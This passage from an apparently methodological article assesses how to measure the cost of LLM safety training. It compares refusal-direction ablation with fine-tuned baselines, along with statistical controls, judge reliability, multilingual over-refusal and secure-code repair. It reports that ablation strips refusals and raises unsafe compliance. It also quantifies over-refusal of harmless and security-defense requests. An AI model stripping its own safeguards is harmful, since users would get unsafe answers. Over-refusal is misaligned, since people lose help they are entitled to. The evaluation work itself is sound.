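| Harmless direction removed | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

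Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of security tasks by exactly as much as removing a random or harmless one. By the last rule, this result does not support the choice of direction. However, unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47 when the refusal direction was removed and hardly changed with the controls. The edit passes its controls on only one of the two outcomes, so a tester has to apply the rules to each outcome separately.

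Although the counts are small, the rise from 0.10 (3 of 30 answers) to 0.47 (14 of 30) is too large to dismiss as chance. The gain in the security score from 0.46 to 0.50 is much weaker evidence. In a pilot with fewer prompts, the same kind of edit lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12.

Removing four directions would make a poor self-ablated baseline, because the edited model behaved like the original on requests that ought to be refused. A tester comparing the two would find no safety effect. The edit might still look like the best one, since it had the highest security score of these conditions and did not increase unsafe compliance.

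A fine-tuned baseline needs a control model that was also fine-tuned, but on harmless data. When Isaac and Gervais trained the models only on harmless general examples, unsafe compliance rose to 0.30. If a tester trained a model to stop refusing and saw the same rise, fine-tuning alone could explain it.

### Subtracting collateral change

Controls can also provide a number to subtract. Suppose a tester wants to measure how much a model's refusal mechanism reduces its helpfulness on harmless requests that sound sensitive, such as questions about medicine doses. The tester scores the answers from 0 to 100 and adds a set of neutral prompts. These results are invented.

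| Prompts | Original | Ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive but harmless | 62 | 74 | +12 |
| Neutral | 80 | 77 | −3 |

The simplest estimate is that safety behaviour lowers the model's score on sensitive prompts by 12 points. This assumes that ablation changed those answers only by removing safety behaviour. That is doubtful, because the ablated model did worse on neutral prompts, where there should have been no refusals to remove.

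A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change on neutral prompts from the change on sensitive ones:

(74 − 62) − (77 − 80) = 12 + 3 = 15.

If ablation also took 3 points off the sensitive answers, removing the safety behaviour must have added 15 to produce a net gain of 12. This assumes that the collateral change is the same on both kinds of prompt. The assumption fails if the direction contains some chemistry or medicine as well as refusal, because the damage then falls mainly on the sensitive prompts. If the damage there were 8 points, removing the safety behaviour must have added 20.

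The estimate also depends on whether damage removes a fixed number of points or a fixed proportion of the score. If it removes a fixed proportion, a loss of 3 points from 80 corresponds to 2.3 points from 62, and the safety cost is 14.3 points. Over-refusal on the neutral prompts would cause a further error, because removing it would raise the neutral score and hide some of the damage. The tester can check for this by counting how often the original model refuses neutral prompts.

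A control ablation gives another estimate. Suppose a random ablation of the same size scores 60 on the sensitive prompts. The safety cost is then

74 − 60 = 14.

This time the tester assumes that the random edit did as much damage to the sensitive answers as the real one and removed no safety behaviour. The Qwen result above shows that the second assumption can fail. If the random edit removed refusals worth 5 points and did 7 points of damage, it would still score 60, but the correct safety cost would be 12 + 7 = 19. The estimate is also too low if the random edit is too gentle, because it then does less damage than the real ablation did.

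The tester can also run the random ablation on the neutral prompts. If the ablated model scores 79 there, the random ablation's difference in differences is (60 − 62) − (79 − 80) = −1. Subtracting this from 15 gives 16. This estimate accounts for damage that differs between the two kinds of prompt, provided the difference is the same under both edits.

None of these corrections deals with residual safety, which would probably make all the estimates too low.

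A tester who gets estimates of 12, 14, 15 and 16 can report the range, since they all lead to much the same conclusion. With estimates of 3 and 15, the conclusion would depend on which assumption is right. In Isaac and Gervais's security scores, the gain of 0.04 shrinks to 0.03 after either correction, subtracting the change in the general score or comparing with the random edit. On 90 answers, a gain of 0.03 is hard to tell from zero.

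### Equal test conditions

All these subtractions assume that the test conditions were the same for every model. Each model should get the same prompts, system prompt, decoding settings, answer format and limit on answer length, and the same judge should score all the answers.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the answer format can affect scores. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

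| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion) | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Changing only the question format and scoring method shifted the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Software extracted the letter from multiple-choice answers, whereas a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the shift may come from the judge. A tester who compared an original model's multiple-choice score with an ablated model's open-ended score could mistake the whole difference for an effect of safety training.

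Using one format for both models removes that error, but the result may still not hold for the other format. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. Raj similarly found that settings chosen for edited models with two-choice questions did not always work in free text. Steering towards refusal lowered the average refusal score in free text from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale of 0 to 4.

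Software around the model can change the format without the tester noticing. One set-up that Gringras tested split each question into smaller tasks and dropped the answer options from most of them. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average. Gringras also had to discard 2,000 records labelled Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered. Testers should therefore log both the text the model receives and which model replies.

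Answer length can also distort the comparison. If an ablated model writes longer answers, a fixed limit cuts off more of them, perhaps before the harmful part. Raj reran unfinished answers with a higher limit and excluded a prompt from all conditions if any answer to it still did not finish. This removed 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, and seven of them involved steering away from refusal. Excluding the whole set keeps the comparison fair for the remaining prompts, but an answer that never ends is also a sign of damage, so the tester should report how many there were.

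The judge should not know which model wrote an answer. Gringras stripped traces of the set-up from the answers before judging, although an ablated model's style may still identify it. Replacing the language-model judge with a search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a second model agreed with the original scores at 0.93 on the bias questions, but only at 0.49 on prompts that test whether a model refuses appropriately. Ablation is meant to change refusals, so the refusal scores most need checking by hand.

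### Paired tests and clustered intervals

Because both models answer the same prompts, the tester should analyse the change on each prompt. Let b be the number of prompts on which the answer becomes unsafe after the edit, c the number on which it becomes safe, and n the total. The change in the unsafe rate and its approximate standard error are

(b − c)/n and √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The random control for Llama-3-8B shows why b and c matter. The number of unsafe answers rose by one, out of 159. If only one answer changed, the standard error is 0.6 points. If 21 became unsafe and 20 became safe, the total still rises by one, but the standard error is 4.0 points and the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 8. Two overall rates cannot distinguish these cases, so testers should publish the results for each prompt.

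Showing that a control had no meaningful effect requires an equivalence test, because a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out an effect. The tester must choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Gringras set this margin at 2 points before collecting the data. One set-up, in which the model could reason and use simple tools in a loop, lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The effect was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. If about a quarter of the answers switch in either direction, showing equivalence within 2 points takes roughly 1,700 prompts, far more than most control ablations use.

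Several answers to one prompt are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a tester collects five answers to each of 100 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the average is larger than for 500 independent answers by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) · 0.8 = 4.2,

so the 500 answers are worth about 119. A clustered interval allows for this. The usual method is to draw whole prompts at random, with all their answers from both models, recalculate the difference and repeat this thousands of times. Closely related prompts, such as ten versions of one jailbreak, should stay together in the same way.

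A confidence interval can't make a test with very few prompts reliable. Frank compared how often models censored politically sensitive Chinese topics and similar Western ones. Baidu's ERNIE censored the Western topics more often, by 50 points, when the test used eight prompts of each kind, but it censored the Chinese topics more often, by 74 points, when the test used 32 of each.

A difference in differences is also less certain than either of its parts. If the changes on sensitive and neutral prompts in the invented example each have a standard error of 3 points, the adjusted estimate of 15 has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2. Its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 23, so the differences between the estimates of 12, 14 and 15 are small relative to the uncertainty.

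Resampling prompts leaves out the variation between ablations and between random controls. A second experiment in *SafeEvo* illustrates this. The researchers trained models to refuse by updating either only the circuit or only a random set of the same size, with four training seeds each. In Mistral, the average unsafe rate was 5.35% with the circuit and 12.58% with the random set. The interval for this 7.2-point difference, calculated by resampling the prompts, runs from 3.8 to 10.9 and so excludes zero.

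The standard deviations across the four seeds were 2.44 and 7.00 points, which give the difference a standard error of

√((2.44² + 7.00²)/4) ≈ 3.7 points.

The difference is less than two standard errors, and with four runs on each side it could be chance. In Llama, the difference of 14.8 points has a standard error of about 3.4, so it is much less likely to be chance. The prompt-based interval supports a claim about those particular trained models on new prompts. To support a claim about circuits and random sets in general, the tester has to resample the runs as well, which is impossible with a single random mask.

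## Testing one question with two kinds of baseline

If a self-ablated baseline and a matched training pair give the same answer to a question, that answer is less likely to result from an error peculiar to one method. Few studies have used both. Yoon and colleagues did so to test whether safety training makes a model less helpful to speakers of some languages than to speakers of others.

Scores from the safety-trained model alone can't settle this question, because they reflect both safety training and language skill. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that LLaMA 2 models refused more harmless requests in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. But in *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, the clearest difference from English on harmless prompts was more irrelevant or incoherent answers, not more refusals.

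### Measuring the cost in each language

Yoon and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal benchmarks: XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains the OR-Bench prompts closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A helpful answer to a harmful request is itself harmful, and ordinary requests rarely trigger safety behaviour, so neither kind of request would have worked.

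The original and ablated versions of each model answered every prompt. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful, seeing each pair twice with the order swapped. Its instructions were to ignore policy and not to reward refusals. The safety cost in language L is the ablated model's win rate,

Cost<sub>L</sub> = P(judge prefers the ablated model's answer | L),

and the gap for that language is Cost<sub>L</sub> − Cost<sub>English</sub>. A cost of 50% means that the judge had no overall preference.

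| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently places a greater burden on people who use other languages than on English speakers. The table supports this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no gap, and in Qwen3 the burden is greatest for English speakers.

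The word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma, because the judge strongly preferred the original model's English answers. Either safety training made those answers more helpful, or ablation made the baseline's answers worse. If ablation did more damage in English than in other languages, part of the 19.3-point gap comes from that damage.

The lengths of the answers suggest that this happened. The ablated Gemma's English answers were typically 0.71 times as long as the original's, while its answers in the other languages were 0.94 to 1.07 times as long. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, Gemma's gap fell to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's to 8.0. That correction may also remove some of the safety effect, since withholding information shortens an answer.

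Refusals are better evidence of unequal treatment. On OR-Bench-Hard, the original Gemma refused 22% of the harmless prompts in English and 33% to 53% in the other five languages. The ablated Gemma refused none in any language, so the original model's refusals probably did not come from failing to understand the prompts.

On XSTest and OR-Bench, refusal rates differed much less than the losses in helpfulness did. Yoon and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to answers that comply but contain less, and the judge's explanations mostly concerned practical detail and breadth of coverage. This finding depends most on the quality of the ablation, because a baseline damaged by ablation can also omit content.

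Llama's small gap doesn't show that its safety training treats languages equally. If a model's original and ablated versions behave almost alike, comparing them will give a result near 50% in every language, whatever the safety training did. Llama's original version refused 7% of the English XSTest prompts and its ablated version refused 8%, and ablation raised its unsafe rate much less than the other models'. A different ablation might have given another result. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports unsafe rates of 14.5% for one original model and 55.5% and 82.5% for two ablated versions of it.

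### Did ablation damage some languages more?

Yoon and colleagues used P-MMEval, a set of multilingual tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, to check whether ablation hurt performance more in some languages than in others. For each language, they compared the points lost to ablation with the points lost in English. The average difference ranged from 0.56 points for Llama to 1.93 for Qwen2.5.

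These differences are small, but they would bias the measured gap in opposite directions for the two models. Gemma lost 2.5 points in English and 3.0 to 4.8 in the other five languages, which would make the ablated model win less often in those languages and so understate the gap. Qwen2.5 lost 2.5 points in English and 0.3 to 1.4 elsewhere, which would exaggerate it. Most of these tests are also multiple choice, so they would not show that the ablated Gemma's English answers had become shorter. Multiple-choice accuracy also did not reveal the damage to the models that Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned.

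A better check used the same judge on 300 everyday instructions that should not trigger safety behaviour. Gemma's gap on these was +6.2 points and Qwen2.5's was −0.1. Subtracting them, as in a difference-in-differences estimate, leaves

19.3 − 6.2 = 13.1 points for Gemma,

10.9 − (−0.1) = 11.0 points for Qwen2.5.

Most of the gap therefore remains in both models. The results give less support to one of Yoon and colleagues' more specific claims, that most models show a positive gap between Chinese and English even though Chinese has plenty of training data. Qwen2.5's gap for Chinese was 5.6 points on the sensitive prompts and 7.1 on the everyday ones, so subtracting the everyday gap leaves no positive gap. Llama's gap for Chinese was −6.0 and Qwen3's was −1.8. Only Gemma still shows a positive gap, of 12.2 points.

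Yoon and colleagues also argue that ablation should affect all languages alike, citing *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). In that study, removing a refusal direction computed from one language raised compliance to about 90% or more in the other languages where the models normally refuse.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found limits to this in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24% to 99%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with about nine in ten harmful requests, and directions computed from those languages did not reliably remove refusals in any language. Adding the English direction made the model refuse more in both languages, but it still complied with over 40% of the requests.

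This probably matters little for the six languages that Yoon and colleagues studied, since the ablated Gemma's unsafe rate was between 82% and 85% in all of them. However, the universality result is only about refusals. Ablating the direction could still damage answers more in some languages than in others, as Gemma's answer lengths suggest.

### Checking the judge

Three native speakers, one per language (English, Korean and Chinese), each compared about 100 pairs of answers without seeing the decisions of the judge, GPT-5-mini. Their agreement with the judge was 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When neither the person nor the judge called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. The person and the judge picked opposite winners in 20 of the 292 comparisons.

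A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar gaps on a subset of the prompts. Translating the answers back into English before judging changed the average gap by less than a point. The judge therefore seems reliable enough for this purpose, though nobody checked its decisions in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai by hand. Good agreement also doesn't show whether the baseline is sound, because people would prefer the original model's answer too if ablation had damaged the other model.

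### A trained pair as the second baseline

For the second estimate, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained checkpoint Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got 20,000 ordinary instructions in several languages. The copy without safety examples then replaced the ablated model in the comparison. The table shows its results beside those for the ablated Qwen3-32B.

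| Language | Cost from the trained pair (8B) | Cost from ablation (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Average of the four non-English languages | 41.6 | 47.9 |
| Gap from English | −16.4 | −9.5 |

Korean is missing because the small trained models often produced broken Korean text. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the two estimates converge, and that there would be no reason for them to match if ablation were creating effects of its own.

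Both methods rank English highest, but the second would do so one time in five even if it ranked the five languages at random. The two methods order the other four languages differently, with Chinese second by ablation and third by training.

The near-identical English figures are less impressive than they look, because the two estimates come from different tests. The trained pair answered prompts from the FalseReject benchmark instead of OR-Bench, without a system prompt, and each pair of answers was judged once instead of twice. In the full results for Qwen3-32B, the English figure is 38.2 on OR-Bench and 48.3 on OR-Bench-Hard, so changing one benchmark could easily move the average by a few points.

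The results for Chinese disagree by 14.1 points. Yoon and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 40 points, an average over 300 prompts has a standard error of

40 / √300 ≈ 2.3 points,

and the difference between two such averages has one of about 3.3. Sampling of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Alibaba gave its released model a lot of safety training in Chinese, whereas their own safety examples were all in English. This is plausible, but it also means that the two baselines measured the effects of different safety training. Ablation on the released model concerns whatever Alibaba did, and the trained pair concerns 20,000 English examples that Alibaba's model may never have seen.

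The English-only examples could also have produced the pattern on their own. A model that learns to refuse from English examples will probably over-refuse most in English, so the trained pair might have shown this pattern even if ablation were a poor method. Applying the same recipe to Gemma's checkpoint might also produce the most over-refusal in English, which would contradict the ablation result for Gemma.

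The trained pair's costs outside English are all below 50%, so the judge preferred the safety-trained model there. The safety examples may have improved its answers generally, perhaps because they were longer or better written than the ordinary instructions that replaced them in the other model's training data. Running the pair on the 300 everyday instructions would test this.

### What the agreement confirms

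The trained pair shows, without any ablation, that adding safety data can change a model's helpfulness by different amounts in different languages. That makes the paper's general idea more credible. It does not confirm the main finding, that helpfulness falls more in other languages than in English, because both Qwen3 estimates are in the opposite direction. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their computing budget allowed only one model family.

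Even within Qwen3, the agreement may depend on whether reasoning is turned on. The comparison uses Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. The full results by benchmark appear to come from the same model with reasoning on, and there the average cost is 41.3 both in English and across the four other languages in the comparison. Chinese (47.5) and Thai (43.1) are above English.

The explanation for Qwen3's reversed gap is also uncertain. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the model's safety mechanism failing to engage in other languages, which leaves users of those languages exposed to harmful answers. But the original Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful requests in English and 3.5% to 10.2% in the other five languages. Ablation raised the unsafe rate by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 in the others. There is little sign of weaker protection except in Korean, where the rise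 was 7 points smaller than in English.

A similar problem affects the claim that most other languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and higher cost. In Gemma, safety training appears to lower the unsafe rate by 78.4 points in English and by 76.2 to 79.0 points in the other languages. With roughly 300 harmful prompts per language, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Gemma's results therefore don't show that protection is weaker in the other languages, though the higher cost may be real.

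Two experiments would test the methods more directly. One is to train a pair from a Gemma or Qwen2.5 checkpoint, using safety data in all six languages, and see whether the positive gap appears. In the other, which needs no new training run, Yoon and colleagues could ablate their own safety-trained 8B model and compare it with the copy trained without safety examples, using the same prompts and judge. If ablation removed only the effect of the safety data, the two models should behave alike in every language. Any difference would combine safety effects that ablation failed to remove with unrelated changes it caused.

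Two kinds of baseline that agree on one outcome may disagree on another. Yuan and colleagues found that the results from OpenAI's controlled and production pairs agreed on helpfulness but not on safety for malicious prompts.

### Repairing vulnerable code with and without refusals

Li and colleagues used only ablated baselines, but they varied the wording of their prompts, which provides some of the evidence that a second baseline would. They asked whether refusal behaviour makes a model less useful to people who defend software. The original and ablated models had to detect vulnerabilities, classify them, find the lines responsible and repair the code.

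In the repair test, Gemma 4 31B and a published ablated version each received 59 Java vulnerabilities in three wordings, or 177 tasks. A response was usable if it contained a patch that software could read. The patch then had to apply to the code, compile, block a known attack and pass the project's remaining tests.

| Stage reached | Original | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
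| Applied | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Attack blocked | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| All tests passed | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The stages are nested, since each patch has to pass one stage before it can enter the next. The share of tasks that end in a compiled patch is therefore the usable share multiplied by the share of usable patches that compile:

original: 0.299 × 0.302 = 0.090,

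ablated: 0.678 × 0.483 = 0.328.

If the original model had produced as many usable patches as the ablated model, and 30.2% of them had still compiled, its compiled share would have risen from 9.0% to about 20.5%. On this calculation, answering more often explains roughly half of the gain (11.4 of 23.7 percentage points).

The split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose instead that the original model still produced 53 usable patches, but they compiled at the ablated model's rate. Its compiled share would be 14.5%, a gain of 5.4 points, and the remaining 18.3 points would come from answering more often. Answering more often therefore accounts for between 48% and 77% of the total gain. Both calculations assume that the extra requests were about as hard as those the original already answered.

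### How much the wording mattered

The code was the same in all three wordings. One used neutral code-review language, another said that the user had permission to inspect the code, and the third used security terms such as "exploitability".

| | Neutral wording: original | Neutral wording: ablated | Security wordings: original | Security wordings: ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 59 | 59 | 118 | 118 |
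| Usable | 32 | 40 | 21 | 80 |
| Compiled | 11 | 19 | 5 | 39 |
| All tests passed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The original model's usable share fell from 54% with neutral wording to 18% with the two security wordings, while the ablated model's stayed at 68%. General damage or improvement from the edit would not easily explain this pattern, because the programming task stayed the same. The pattern is good evidence that the original model reacts to security language and that ablation removes much of this reaction.

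The case is weaker with neutral wording. The ablated model produced more usable patches and more that compiled, but one fewer that passed every test. The original model's 27 unusable responses to neutral prompts also may not have been refusals. It produced usable answers to similar neutral prompts for 68 of 71 Python tasks and 62 of 65 C and C++ tasks, so something about the Java task or its required format may have caused the failures.

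The ablated model did worse on those other languages. It gave usable answers for 61 of the Python tasks and 54 of the C and C++ tasks. It reached the final stage on 5 Python tasks and 4 C and C++ tasks, compared with 6 and 7 for the original. The final counts are too small to rank the models, but the drop in usable answers may be a side effect of the ablation. These results give a team no reason to prefer the ablated model for neutral requests in Python or C.

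### Did only the safety state change?

Li and colleagues describe their work as a controlled study that "varies only safety state", but the evidence better fits their own caveat that the comparison is not perfectly isolated. They used the same prompts, serving software and deterministic settings for both versions of Gemma, which removes many confounds. But they evaluated the ablated model as released, after a third party had edited, compressed and converted it.

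They also report no control ablation. This matters most on the detection, classification and line-finding tasks, where refusals cannot explain much of any difference because about 97% of both Gemma models' answers were usable. In a larger line-finding test, the ablated Gemma's first choice was correct 10.1% of the time and the original's 9.0%, a difference that could be chance. A Qwen pair showed a clearer improvement, from 4.1% to 7.0%. Removing a habit of caution might have caused it, but so might an unrelated effect of the ablation.

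A random ablation of the same size, run on the same tasks, would help to separate these explanations. A fine-tuned model would be a poor second baseline for this question. When Isaac and Gervais fine-tuned their small Qwen models on authorised security tasks, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 after removing the refusal direction. Most of the 0.41-point gain from fine-tuning probably came from practice at the tasks, so treating the fine-tuned model as the original without its safety training would overstate how much refusals lower the score.
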